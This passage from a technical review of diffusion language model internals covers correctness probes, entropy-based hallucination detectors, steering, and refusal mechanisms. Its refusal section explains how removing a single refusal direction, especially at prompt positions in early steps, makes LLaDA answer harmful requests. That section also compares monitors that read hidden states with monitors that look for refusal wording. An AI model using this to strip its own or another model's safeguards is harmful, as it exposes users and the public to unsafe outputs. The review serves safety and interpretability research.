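These hidden states come from the last denoising step, when the program is nearly finished. Because every attempt is at the same step, the probe is unlikely to be detecting denoising progress. But the result doesn't show that the signal exists midway through denoising, a question Miglani and colleagues leave to later work. The signal also isn't unique to diffusion models, since the same kind of probe scored 0.70 on the autoregressive Qwen3-Coder, though only 0.56 on GLM-4.5-Air.

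### Errors under more and more masks

The closest work to reading a model partway through denoising is a study of translation. In *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used LLaDA 8B Instruct to judge Chinese-to-English translations by 13 other systems. Human annotators had already marked the errors. The researchers masked part of each translation at random, averaged LLaDA's hidden states over the masked positions, and trained probes to predict whether the passage contained a major error. They also trained probes to predict the type of token behind each mask. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.

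| Probe | 10% masked | 50% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major error, linear (AUROC) | 0.659 | 0.652 | 0.523 |
| Major error, small neural network (AUROC) | 0.737 | 0.691 | 0.568 |
| Type of masked token, linear (F1) | 0.830 | 0.611 | 0.244 |

AUROC is the same measure as AUC, here computed over all passages. The linear probe scores almost as well at 50% masking as at 10%, then falls nearly to chance at 90%. The larger probe scores higher at every masking rate and declines more steadily.

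Much of this decline is unavoidable. If a translation has one wrong word, random masking at 10% leaves that word visible nine times in ten, and masking at 90% leaves it visible one time in ten. LLaDA's hidden states can't reflect a word it never received. In a live run, the masks also cover words that the model has not written yet, so it may not have made the mistake yet. The experiment therefore measures how well LLaDA's states reflect errors in someone else's text as more of that text is masked. It provides little evidence about whether they predict LLaDA's own errors.

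Liu and colleagues tested their probes on held-out groups of passages, but they call them a small sanity check. They report no comparison with passage length, although longer passages have more room for errors.

### Entropy along a whole run

Other researchers ignore hidden states and use only the model's output probabilities, but at every step of the run. The entropy at position $i$ and step $k$ is

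$$H_k(i)=-\sum_v p_{k,i}(v)\log p_{k,i}(v)$$

where $p_{k,i}(v)$ is the probability of word $v$.

A response of 128 tokens in 64 steps produces 8,192 entropy values, so a detector has to choose among them. *DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) drops the end-of-text padding and computes three numbers at each step from the remaining positions: the average entropy, the highest entropy, and the average of the $k$ highest. One small network, trained only on correct answers, predicts from the question how these three numbers would change over a correct run. A second network compares the prediction with the actual run, using learned weights for each step, and outputs the risk that the answer is wrong.

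Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, train nothing. At each step they count only the tokens that the sampler is committing at that moment, and they give later steps more weight:

$$\mathrm{TRE}=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{k}{T}\sum_{i\in N_k}H_k(i)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $N_k$ is the set of positions committed at step $k$.

Suppose LLaDA answers two questions in four steps, one word per step. Asked where the Shining Path operated, it correctly writes "They operated in Peru". Asked which state has a certain Disney beach hotel, it writes "It is in Florida", but the hotel is in Hawaii. Both questions come from Qian and colleagues, but the shortened answers and the entropies below are invented. Bold marks the step at which the sampler commits the word, and the first three rows apply to both answers.

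| Word | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They / It | **0.2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| operated / is | 0.6 | **0.3** | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.2** | 0 |
| Peru | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.2** |
| Florida | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | **1.5** |

For the answer about Peru, TRE is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.55. For Florida, the last term is 1.5 and the total is 1.85. DynHD would also take the shape of the highest-entropy curve as input. The highest entropy is the same in both runs through the halfway point (1.2, 0.8), then keeps falling for Peru (0.5, 0.2) but rises for Florida (1.0, 1.5).

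Entropy can rise as the text fills in. Knowing one more word lowers the uncertainty on average over the possible words, but a particular word can raise it. Suppose the next word is "Queen" with probability 0.4, in which case the name must be Victoria, or "Sir" with probability 0.6, in which case ten other names are equally likely. The entropy of the name is 2.05 nats before the choice. It falls to zero after "Queen" but rises to 2.30 after "Sir", which the sampler would pick.

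### How the two detectors compare

Both teams tested LLaDA 8B Instruct and Dream 7B Instruct on TriviaQA (factual questions), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and CommonsenseQA (multiple choice). Both used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each answer was right. The table gives AUROC in percent. TraceDet is an earlier trained detector that picks out informative steps, and semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

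| Detector | LLaDA, TriviaQA, 64 steps | LLaDA, HotpotQA, 64 steps | LLaDA, CommonsenseQA, 64 steps | LLaDA, all settings | Dream, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 67.3 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| TraceDet | 74.1 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 80.8 |
| DynHD | 86.2 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| TRE | 86.5 | 88.1 | 75.0 | 82.7 | 81.1 |

Nobody has compared DynHD and TRE in the same experiment. Weng and colleagues left DynHD out because its code was not yet public, though three people worked on both papers. The two papers report identical scores for the older methods, even though one describes a test set of 300 answers and the other starts from 800 questions, so at least some of these scores were probably copied from earlier work. With 300 answers, half of them wrong, an AUROC of 85 has a standard error of about two points. The two detectors' averages are too close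 to rank them.

Qian and colleagues claim that DynHD beats TraceDet by an average of 12.2 points, but that holds only for LLaDA. On Dream the lead is 3.5 points, and TraceDet does better in two of the six settings. DynHD's average fell to 72.9 when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. TRE avoids this problem because it needs no training, although Weng and colleagues chose its form after inspecting entropy curves from the same benchmarks.

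The results are discouraging for detecting wrong answers midway through a run. In Weng and colleagues' curves, right and wrong answers differ little early in the run and separate sharply near the end. DynHD's learned weights are also concentrated on the final steps. The sampler produces part of this pattern because it commits the words with the highest confidence first and leaves the less certain ones for later. In the example, the four words have an average entropy of 0.70 at step 1, and the three left after the first commitment average 0.87. This also explains why the weight $k/T$ matters so little. Giving all steps equal weight lowered TRE's score on LLaDA by at most 1.1 points.

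Both methods rely on high entropy, so they can't detect confident mistakes, like many of those in Lu's experiment. The best signal also depends on the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) scored many signals on Dream, using a scale where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is ideal. A statistic based on remasking scored 0.45 on TriviaQA and 0.03 on MMLU. The probability of the whole answer, a standard measure for autoregressive models, scored 0.15 on TriviaQA and 0.71 on MMLU.

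### Long answers and garbled words

TRE is a sum, so it grows with the length of the answer. A correct answer of 20 words, committed one word per step with an entropy of 0.2 each, would score 2.1, higher than the wrong answer about Florida. Weng and colleagues want the score to reflect both the amount of uncertain text and the uncertainty per word, but they report no comparison with a detector that uses only length. That comparison is needed because right and wrong answers can differ greatly in length. In one pair of examples from Qian and colleagues, the right answer is "Yes." and the wrong one is a sentence of sixteen words.

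Garbled text is another possible shortcut. Weng and colleagues show wrong answers such as "Kykonos", "ThesmPs" and "Grant Sunab", which a spelling check would have caught. Such errors may be common. In *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), annotators labelled 200 hallucinated outputs from diffusion models and found incomplete denoising, where nonsensical tokens derail the response, in 60% of the cases from LLaDA 8B. An entropy detector may be flagging a good deal of broken text along with the plausible falsehoods that people usually need help spotting.

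The studies differ in how far they guard against such shortcuts.

| Study | Held-out test | Control for simple features |
|---|---|---|
| Miglani and colleagues | Separate problems, but best layer chosen on the test scores | Same-problem comparison, one-symbol edits, output entropy |
| Liu and colleagues (probes) | Separate groups of passages | None reported |
| Qian and colleagues | 300 separate questions, plus transfer to other datasets | Padding removed, no length baseline |
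| Weng and colleagues | Nothing to train, but design chosen on the same benchmarks | No length baseline |

*Unsure but Certain* (2026) has the strictest design. It fits its confidence methods for LLaDA and Dream on 200 prompts, tests them once on 400 others, and compares them with ten simple signals, including token entropy and answer length.

### Steering towards passing code

A probe that ranks programs correctly supplies a direction that can be added to the model's activations while it writes. Miglani and colleagues tried this with DiffuCoder. In their first sweep, 43.3% of programs passed without steering, and 42.9% passed when they added random directions of the same length. Steering towards passing code lowered the pass rate to 38.8%, and steering towards failing code lowered it to 29.8%.

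They then tested more conditions on 30 tasks, adding each direction at layer 18 at every one of 32 steps. In some conditions they changed all response positions, and in others only those still masked, where the sampler can still choose the token. The table gives the number of programs that passed, with the number that compiled in brackets.

| Direction | Positions | Added | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
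| None | | 15 (26) | |
| Probe | All | 14 (24) | 5 (16) |
| Probe | Masked only | 15 (25) | 10 (21) |
| Random | All | 15 (22) | 14 (24) |
| Random | Masked only | 16 (25) | not run |
| Learned | All | 5 (9) | 15 (27) |
| Learned | Masked only | 7 (12) | not run |

With 30 tasks, scores of 14, 15 and 16 are indistinguishable, and repeated runs of the untreated model gave different counts in an earlier sweep. But the fall from 15 to 5 when the probe direction was reversed is too large to dismiss, and random pushes of the same size didn't cause a similar drop, so the model does respond to this direction. Steering with it can break working code, often by stopping it from compiling, but doesn't fix failing code.

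To try to do better than the probe, the team started from the probe direction and adjusted it to raise the probability of the correct solutions to a handful of problems. The learned direction ended up nearly at right angles to the probe direction, and only 9 of the 30 programs compiled with it. With so few solutions to learn from, the direction probably fitted their particular tokens.

Miglani and colleagues suggest that a single pass/fail verdict is too coarse to repair code, because failing programs need different repairs. Suppose fixing one bug requires moving the hidden state by (1, 2) and fixing another requires moving it by (1, −2). The difference in means between passing and failing programs is then (1, 0). This direction separates the two groups well because both bugs fall short along the first axis, but adding it fixes neither bug. Later layers may also undo the change, as they did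 with LLaDA's progress signal.

The steering test has another problem. The probe work used states from the last step, when the text is nearly complete. If the steering direction came from the same kind of state, adding it from the first step assumes that it represents the same thing when the response is still all masks. Steering with a direction taken from the masked states of an early step would be a fairer test, but nobody has reported doing this for correctness.

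Miglani and colleagues cite two studies that found the same gap between detecting and correcting errors in autoregressive models, one on hallucinations and one on a clinical triage task. Timing makes the gap worse. For a small autoregressive Qwen model, *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026) found that early predictions of failure were noisy but left time to act, while later ones were more reliable but often came too late. In a diffusion model that never revises a committed token, a signal that peaks in the final steps also often comes too late.

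### Masking the wrong words again

A sampler can turn a suspected error back into a mask without changing the hidden states, but this requires knowing which word is wrong. One test hides each committed word in turn and checks how much probability the network gives it. For "3 + 4 = 12", a good model would give "+" a low probability given "3 □ 4 = 12". *NAVIRA* (2026) explains that checking every word this way takes one pass per word, so a method called PRISM trains a small extra module to estimate these probabilities.

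The test fails when the errors are consistent with each other. In "3 + 4 = 7", every token fits its neighbours, although the question about pens required multiplication. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) points out that a wrong word can also look stable early in a run because the words that would contradict it are still masked. The same paper calculates the gain from remasking with perfect detection. If 10 of 100 committed words are wrong, a perfect detector masks those 10, while masking 10 words at random removes about one error and nine good words.

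Real detectors are far from perfect. Liu and colleagues masked and rebuilt each translation 100 times at each masking rate and counted how often each word changed. Using LLaDA's counts to detect human-marked errors gave an AUROC of 0.67 at best, compared with 0.63 using an autoregressive model's word probabilities. At a fixed threshold, the best F1 was 0.23, so a sampler that used these counts to choose which words to mask would leave many errors in place, mask many good words, or both.

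Once a detector flags a word, masking it seems better than replacing it immediately. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) kept the detector fixed and varied only the repair, and remasking worked better with every detector on a controlled dataset. A wrong replacement influences the model's predictions at every other position, while a mask removes the wrong word and lets the model choose again in the next pass with more context.

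*Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) trains a model to correct its own errors by replacing some of the true words with the model's wrong guesses and teaching it to restore the originals. During generation, the sampler alternates between filling masks and revising words already in the text. Because this ability comes from extra training, the method's success would not show that an ordinary LLaDA or Dream model already has the right correction in its hidden states.

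## Refusal directions across denoising steps

Adding a direction for passing code did not repair failing programs. Changing a single direction has a much stronger effect on refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* for 13 open autoregressive chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a refusal direction by taking the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Erasing this direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

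They called the result an existence proof and did not settle what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger", which usually leads the model to refuse.

### More than one direction

Later work has kept the basic result but found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent instead of averaging prompts to search for vectors that raise refusal when added, lower it when removed, and do not change answers to harmless requests. They found cones of such vectors with up to five dimensions. A two-dimensional cone consists of every mix of two perpendicular vectors $a$ and $b$ with weights of zero or more, such as $0.6a + 0.8b$, and every such mix controls refusal.

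The difference in means is therefore one of many ways to find a refusal direction, and removing the direction it gives can have side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but 52.8% with the difference-in-means direction removed and 56.7% with the direction found by gradient descent removed. The difference-in-means direction evidently represents more than refusal.

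In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of requests, including dangerous ones, incomplete ones and ones that ask for abilities the model lacks. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of 53 to 66 degrees. Adding any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusal of harmful and harmless requests together, though the style of the refusals differed. In the main comparison, Gemma refused more than 90% of both kinds of request whichever direction was added. Differences between directions are hard to detect when the model refuses nearly everything, but the team saw a similar pattern when they added the directions at lower strength.

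Removing the safety direction separated the kinds of refusal better. Without it, the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests that had nothing to do with safety. The study's three models each had between seven and nine billion parameters.

Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate processes. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that autoregressive models have one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in one reasoning model, refusal also depends on the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

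### One direction from the prompt alone

Shnaidman and colleagues applied the original method to LLaDA 8B Instruct, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA, a diffusion model that handles images as well as text. They averaged hidden states from the prompt alone over 128 harmful requests that the model refused and 128 harmless ones, then used a small validation set to choose one of the candidate vectors. When they projected that vector out during generation, the two LLaDA models' refusal rate on 100 new harmful requests fell from 97–98% to 7% or less, and a separate safety classifier rated most of the answers unsafe.

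The classifier's ratings help rule out that steering simply broke the model, since a model that produced gibberish would stop apologising but would not give answers that a classifier rates as harmful. The ratings don't show that the answers were any good. In one published example, LLaDA-1.5's steered answer has nothing to do with the request.

The team did not compare the vector with a random one, a control that Rulli and colleagues used for the progress signal. A random vector would be a weak test. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a hidden state's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so projecting it out changes almost nothing. A stronger test would be to remove a direction unrelated to safety along which hidden states vary just as much, such as the difference between two harmless topics.

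They also only removed the direction. Arditi and colleagues based their claim on adding it as well, which tests whether the direction is enough to produce refusal. This study shows only that refusal in diffusion models largely depends on the direction.

The evidence is strongest for LLaDA. LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of the same model, so its similar results are not an independent replication. MMaDA initially refused only 26% of the requests, and its refusal rate fell to between 12% and 16%, depending on the source of the vector, which is a small change on 100 requests. Its validation results were also less specific, because vectors from many places lowered its safety scores, whereas only a few did in the LLaDA models.

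Because of the choice of prompts, what the direction represents is as unclear as it was in 2024. The model refused every harmful request in the average, so the vector mixes signals of harm with signals of refusal. Harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses would help separate the two.

### Reading the direction before the request

A chat model receives each request between fixed markers that open and close the user's turn. In an autoregressive model, a difference in means taken at an opening marker is exactly zero, because the activations there cannot depend on the request that follows.

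Shnaidman and colleagues found that in LLaDA, a refusal vector computed from an earlier position worked about as well as one computed after the request. Refusal fell to 4% with the earlier vector and 0% with the later one in LLaDA, and to 6% and 7% in LLaDA-1.5. With 100 requests, these differences are too small to matter. The best vector in the validation runs still came from after the request in all three models.

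The two vectors may not be the same. If diffusion models have refusal cones like those Wollschläger and colleagues describe, even quite different directions would be expected to have similar effects. The angle between the two vectors would help settle this. The result also shows only where a researcher can read the direction. The team removed the vector everywhere, whichever source it came from, so the test does not show that the network itself uses the opening markers to determine whether it refuses.

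Dream should behave like LLaDA here, but Shnaidman and colleagues did not test it. DiffusionGemma encodes the prompt from left to right, so the difference at the opening markers should be zero.

### English and Chinese

LLaDA was trained mostly on English, Chinese and code. Shnaidman and colleagues computed a refusal direction from English prompts, removed it, and tested the model on harmful requests machine-translated into Chinese. They also did the reverse, removing a direction computed from Chinese prompts and testing on the English requests. In both cases refusals fell to 3% or less.

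Their phrase list contains only English expressions, such as "I'm sorry", so it would miss a refusal written in Chinese. The classifier's ratings are therefore better evidence. The share of answers rated safe fell from 99% to 31% with the English direction on Chinese requests, and from 100% to 9% with the Chinese direction on English requests. Two of the unsteered scores seem to be in the wrong columns, since the English test set has a refusal rate of 97% in the main results and 86% in this comparison. This makes it hard to tell which direction transferred better, but the effect is large either way.

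The direction therefore does not depend on particular English or Chinese words, but it may depend on subject matter, because the Chinese requests are translations of English ones.

The team also applied the logit lens to the prompts. For both languages, the middle layers mostly returned Chinese words, and the last layers switched back to the language of the input. They present this only as a description. The pattern fits the idea of a shared representation. However, the lens returns few of LLaDA's final words from the middle layers, so the Chinese words could also come from reading those layers in the wrong coordinates.

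Across architectures the transfer failed, since removing LLaDA's direction from the autoregressive Llama 3 had no measurable effect.

### The first steps and the prompt

Shnaidman and colleagues removed the refusal direction during only some of the denoising steps in LLaDA 8B to find out when it matters. Removing it in the first steps of each block lowered the safety ratings most, and each additional step lowered them by less. Removing it only at the end of each block had little effect unless the removal period extended back into the early steps. Removing it in the first steps of only the first block lowered the ratings about as much as doing so in every block.

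LLaDA passes only committed text from one step to the next, so a change made in the first steps can affect later steps only through the few tokens committed during those first steps. Once the refusal direction is no longer being removed, the network processes the same harmful request without edits to its hidden states, but it still doesn't return to refusing. Those few early tokens seem to affect whether the model refuses more than anything it later computes from the prompt.

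These runs can't separate the effect of early denoising steps from the effect of early words. When the model generates text in blocks, the first steps of the first block also write the beginning of the response, where refusals usually start.

In another test, removing the direction only at prompt positions produced most of the full effect, while removing it only at response positions changed little. The study is therefore mainly about how the network reads the prompt in the early steps, and much less about a refusal signal that stays in the response as it forms. This conclusion combines two experiments, because the team varied steps and positions separately.

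Removing the direction at response positions, in every layer and at every step, had only a weak effect, and LLaDA still refused. Whatever leads those positions to produce an apology must therefore largely take some form other than this vector. The vector may mark the request as harmful, or as one to refuse, while the model processes the prompt, and attention may then turn this into ordinary predictions of words such as "sorry". Alternatively, the network may hold a refusal signal at masked positions, but in a direction that an average over prompts without masks could not find.

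The results by layer support the same conclusion. Removing the direction only in the earliest layers did almost nothing, and removing it only in the last ones did much less than removing it from the middle layers onwards. Refusal depends on information moving from the prompt to the response, and much of it has probably moved before the last layers. The progress signal, by contrast, had its strongest effects near the output.

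### How long refusal wording lasts

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, tracked refusal in LLaDA and Dream through word probabilities. On one set of harmful requests, 97% of LLaDA's safe answers used the same kind of apology. The words "sorry" and "can't" were top predictions mostly in the first 8% of the denoising steps and near the beginning of the response.

They first needed a list of refusal words. They ran the instruction-tuned model and its base version on the same harmful requests and picked the words whose early probability was higher in the tuned model, then dropped those that were also common in answers to coding tasks. At each position and step, they added up the probabilities of the words on the list to get the refusal mass:

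$$m_i(t)=\sum_{v\in V_{\text{ref}}}p_{t,i}(v)$$

Here $V_{\text{ref}}$ is the list and $p_{t,i}(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ at position $i$ and step $t$. The signal counts as active when the mass exceeds a threshold taken from the coding tasks, about 0.006 for LLaDA. Persistence is the longest unbroken run of active steps before the sampler commits the position.

Suppose the mass at one position takes these invented values, and the sampler commits a word there at step 8.

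| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal mass | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Active | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

The longest run covers steps 4 to 6, so the persistence is 3. The signal is strongest at step 2, but strength doesn't affect the measure once the mass is over the threshold.

The next table gives the results for the positions near the start of the response.

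| | LLaDA, safe answers | LLaDA, unsafe answers | Dream, safe answers | Dream, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal word was the top prediction at some point | 100% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| The sampler committed a refusal word | 98% | 4.1% | 100% | 2% |
| Average persistence, in steps | 21.28 | 7.41 | 18.77 | 4.86 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a refusal signal usually appears during the denoising of an unsafe answer but fades before the sampler commits it. A correct answer can be lost in the same way, appearing in a draft but not in the final text.

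The figures of 96% and 98% are probably too high. LLaDA's ten leading refusal words include "but", "information" and "provide", which also appear in ordinary prose. The filter removed words that are common in answers to coding tasks, which contain little prose. Repeating the measurement on harmless questions with prose answers would show how often these words appear when there is nothing to refuse.

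The difference in persistence is harder to explain away, but it is partly to be expected, because nearly all of LLaDA's safe answers are apologies, and the words of an apology will tend to be likely for some time before the sampler commits them. The safe and unsafe answers probably also respond to different kinds of requests. Unsafe answers made up only about 1 to 9% of LLaDA's responses on the four sets of requests used for these measurements, and they were much more common on the two sets altered to get past its training. Comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same request, as Miglani and colleagues did with programs, would remove the difference in requests.

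### Early steps or early words

Wang and colleagues also separated the effect of a refusal's position from the effect of the denoising step at which it appears, since the two are confounded when a model generates in blocks. They placed a short refusal at different positions in the blank response of the base models, which have had no safety training. The refusal was there from the first step, so only its position varied. The figures are the percentage of unsafe answers.

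| Model | No refusal inserted | At the beginning | Halfway through | Three quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Base | 86.3 | 7.7 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream 7B Base | 66.5 | 10.9 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

In LLaDA, a refusal early in denoising halves the rate of unsafe answers even when it appears near the end of the text. In Dream, a refusal in that position lowers the rate by only about six points. The paper's claim that early commitments matter regardless of position fits LLaDA better than Dream. In both models, the beginning of the response has by far the most influence.

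In a second experiment, they let the models write normally, except that at one chosen step they committed "sorry" or "can't" if either was the top prediction at any position. In the base models, doing this in the first few steps made answers safer, but after step 8 the rate of unsafe answers gradually returned to normal. The safety effect may weaken partly because of the rule itself, since later steps have fewer masked positions where a refusal word could be the top prediction.

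They turned this into a decoding rule that commits a refusal word if its signal stays active for three steps early in the run and outweighs words that suggest compliance. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream, with almost no change in GSM8K scores. There is little evidence that persistence itself matters. On a test with 100 requests, LLaDA gave eight unsafe answers without the rule, and seven, eight, six and five when the signal had to last one, two, three and four steps respectively. They measured usefulness on maths problems and news classification, which rarely trigger refusals, so we don't know how often the rule causes needless refusals.

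### Wording and hidden states

Refusal mass and the refusal direction can vary independently. Refusal mass describes the output at one position and one denoising step. It depends on a list of words, so a polite refusal that uses none of them would leave it near zero. The refusal direction describes the hidden states of the prompt before any response exists, and its transfer to Chinese suggests that it isn't tied to particular words.

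Shnaidman and colleagues used the same refusal direction at every step, but LLaDA's prompt states shift as the response fills in, so a direction computed halfway through a run might differ from the one computed at the start. Removing the direction in the first steps produces most of the effect, so the results would look much the same whether or not it still represented refusal later. The figure of 21.28 steps therefore cannot be used to estimate how long the refusal direction stays active.

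Neither team measured both the prompt's component along the refusal direction and the refusal mass at the start of the response in the same runs. One could record both at every step. If they faded together in unsafe answers, the wording would be a fair guide to the hidden state. If the component stayed high while the refusal mass fell, the network would still be flagging the request while writing an unsafe answer, much as Zhao and colleagues found in autoregressive models. A monitor that read the prompt's hidden states could then catch answers that a monitor of refusal words would miss.

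## What changes inside a network when it is converted

Removing LLaDA's refusal direction from Llama 3 had no effect, as one would expect of two networks that started from different random weights. Dream's developers instead converted it from Qwen2.5 by training Qwen2.5's weights further with a diffusion loss and two-way attention. Much of what researchers know about the insides of autoregressive models would still apply to converted models if conversion left those insides in place.

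### Turning Qwen2.5 into Dream

Qwen2.5 had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the diffusion training by Ye and colleagues added only about 3%.

Conversion removes the causal mask from the attention layers. An attention head gives every position $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ for its relevance to position $i$, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

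The sum covers only positions up to $i$ in Qwen2.5 but the whole sequence in Dream. This change needs no new parameters, since the matrices that score earlier positions can also score later ones, but it leaves less attention weight for the earlier positions. Suppose the second of three tokens has scores of 2 for the first token, 1 for itself and 2 for the third. With the causal mask, the first two tokens get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Without it, the three tokens get 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42.

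Qwen2.5's training never shaped its attention scores for later positions, so its first outputs after conversion are poor. When Ye and colleagues converted a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the loss was high at first, which they attributed to the change in attention. It still stayed below the loss of a model trained from scratch throughout the 200-billion-token run, and starting from Llama 3.2 helped most in the early stages.

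Two-way attention also makes next-word prediction useless as a training task, because the network can attend to the next word. The masked diffusion loss replaces it. Autoregressive models don't use a mask token, so the network has to learn the token's embedding during conversion.

Dream keeps Qwen2.5's one-position offset, in which each position predicts the token to its right, following DiffuLLaMA, an earlier conversion of Llama 2. In the pens example, the text after the first step is "□ has □ □ □ □ □ pens". Dream predicts the first token after "has" from the hidden state at "has", as Qwen2.5 would. It predicts the next token from the hidden state at a mask, which Qwen2.5 never had to do. Without the offset, every position would have to predict its own token instead, and Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid disturbing what the weights already did.

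They also changed how much each gap counts in the loss. LLaDA's loss gives all masked words in a text the same weight, while Dream's gives more weight to gaps with known words nearby:

$$w_n=\frac12\sum_{i\ \text{visible}}p\,(1-p)^{|n-i|-1}$$

Here $n$ is the masked position, and $p$ controls how quickly the influence of a visible word fades with distance. With an illustrative $p$ = 0.5, the weight is 0.27 for the gap right after "has" and 0.13 for the gap two places further on. Training therefore concentrates on gaps next to visible words, including the next-word prediction Qwen2.5 was originally trained on.

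The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. According to Ye and colleagues, a rate that is too high quickly destroys the left-to-right knowledge in the starting weights, and one that is too low may keep the network from learning to denoise. They give no figures for either effect. They tuned the rate for performance, so Dream's final weights are a compromise between preserving that knowledge and learning to denoise.

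### What matching similarity profiles show

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5, Dream and LLaDA layer by layer. They measured the cosine similarity between each token's hidden states after consecutive layers, and also compared the states of neighbouring tokens within a layer.

In LLaDA, the similarity between adjacent layers stays above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13, then becomes lower and more varied. Dream and Qwen2.5 have no such plateau, and their curves are close to each other throughout the network. Neighbouring tokens also have very similar states in the first half of LLaDA, while in Dream and Qwen2.5 the state changes a lot from one token to the next at every depth. Goel and colleagues call this pattern in Dream and Qwen2.5 recency bias, and conclude that the starting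 weights have a lasting effect.

Both measurements compare vectors within one model. They never compare a vector in Dream with the matching vector in Qwen2.5, and this limits what they can show about features. Suppose a token's state in one model is (1, 0) after some layer and (0.8, 0.6) after the next, a cosine of 0.8. In another model the states are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine is again 0.8, because the second pair is the first pair turned by 90 degrees. If the direction (1, 0) stands for "favourable review" in the first model, the same direction gives a reading of 0 instead of 1 in the second. In general, for any rotation $R$,

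$$(Rh)\cdot(Rh')=h\cdot h'$$

so one could rotate every hidden state in a network and leave both of Goel and colleagues' curves unchanged while moving every feature.

A difference between two similarity curves doesn't prove that the features differ either. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding a component of 3 to both along a third axis raises the cosine to 0.9 without changing the original two features. LLaDA's plateau could partly come from a large component that many states share. For example, adjacent mask tokens start from the same embedding, which raises the similarity between tokens in a diffusion model. Masks alone can't explain the gap between LLaDA and Dream, since Dream has them too.

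The match between Dream and Qwen2.5 still makes it plausible that Dream's layers divide up the work much as Qwen2.5's do. Two networks with unrelated weights would probably not share such a detailed profile, and 580 billion tokens of training are unlikely to have rotated every layer in the same way. Testing whether a particular feature survived requires running the same text through both models and comparing their states directly, or moving a direction from one model to the other.

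Goel and colleagues also tested skipping layers. They skipped a few of the layers that change the direction of the hidden state least, never two in a row. The table gives the percentage of its original score that each model kept, averaged here over GSM8K, MATH-500 and two coding tests.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA Instruct | Dream Base | Dream Instruct | Qwen2.5 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 78 | 85 | 85 |
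| 4 | 93 | 65 | 29 | 43 |
| 6 | 92 | 17 | 4 | 5 |

Removing six layers, about a fifth of the network, barely affects LLaDA but stops the other models from working. LLaDA did worse in the ten-question test by Zhong and colleagues, but they removed adjacent layers, and Goel and colleagues also found that this does far more damage once eight layers are missing.

Dream Base holds up better than Qwen2.5 Instruct when four layers are skipped, which Goel and colleagues take as a sign that diffusion training partly rearranged the network. But Dream Base is not instruction-tuned, and Dream Instruct, the closer match, did worse than Qwen2.5 Instruct on all four tests with the same number of layers skipped. The Qwen2.5 figures also need some caution, because its full network scored only 62% on GSM8K in this setup, against 91.6% in Ye and colleagues' tests. Something in the prompts or sampling was already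 lowering its score.

The claim that the diffusion objective produces LLaDA's spare layers rests on a single model trained from scratch. LLaDA also differs from Qwen2.5 in its data, developers and amount of training, any of which could contribute.

### Which circuits survive

A circuit is a small set of network components, such as attention heads, and the connections through which they carry out a task. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) looked for the same circuits before and after conversion in two pairs of models, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream Base and Llama 2 7B with DiffuLLaMA.

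They used four tasks. In the first, the model completes a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with the right name. In the second, it supplies a year later than one already mentioned. In the third, Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 24 from 4, 6 and 8 as 6 × (8 − 4). In the fourth, it fills in a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

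To find the connections that matter, they paired each prompt with a corrupted one that has a different right answer, for instance by changing who gives the toy. A connection from component $u$ to component $v$ then gets the score

$$a_{u\to v}=(z_u^{\text{corrupted}}-z_u^{\text{clean}})\cdot\bar g_v$$

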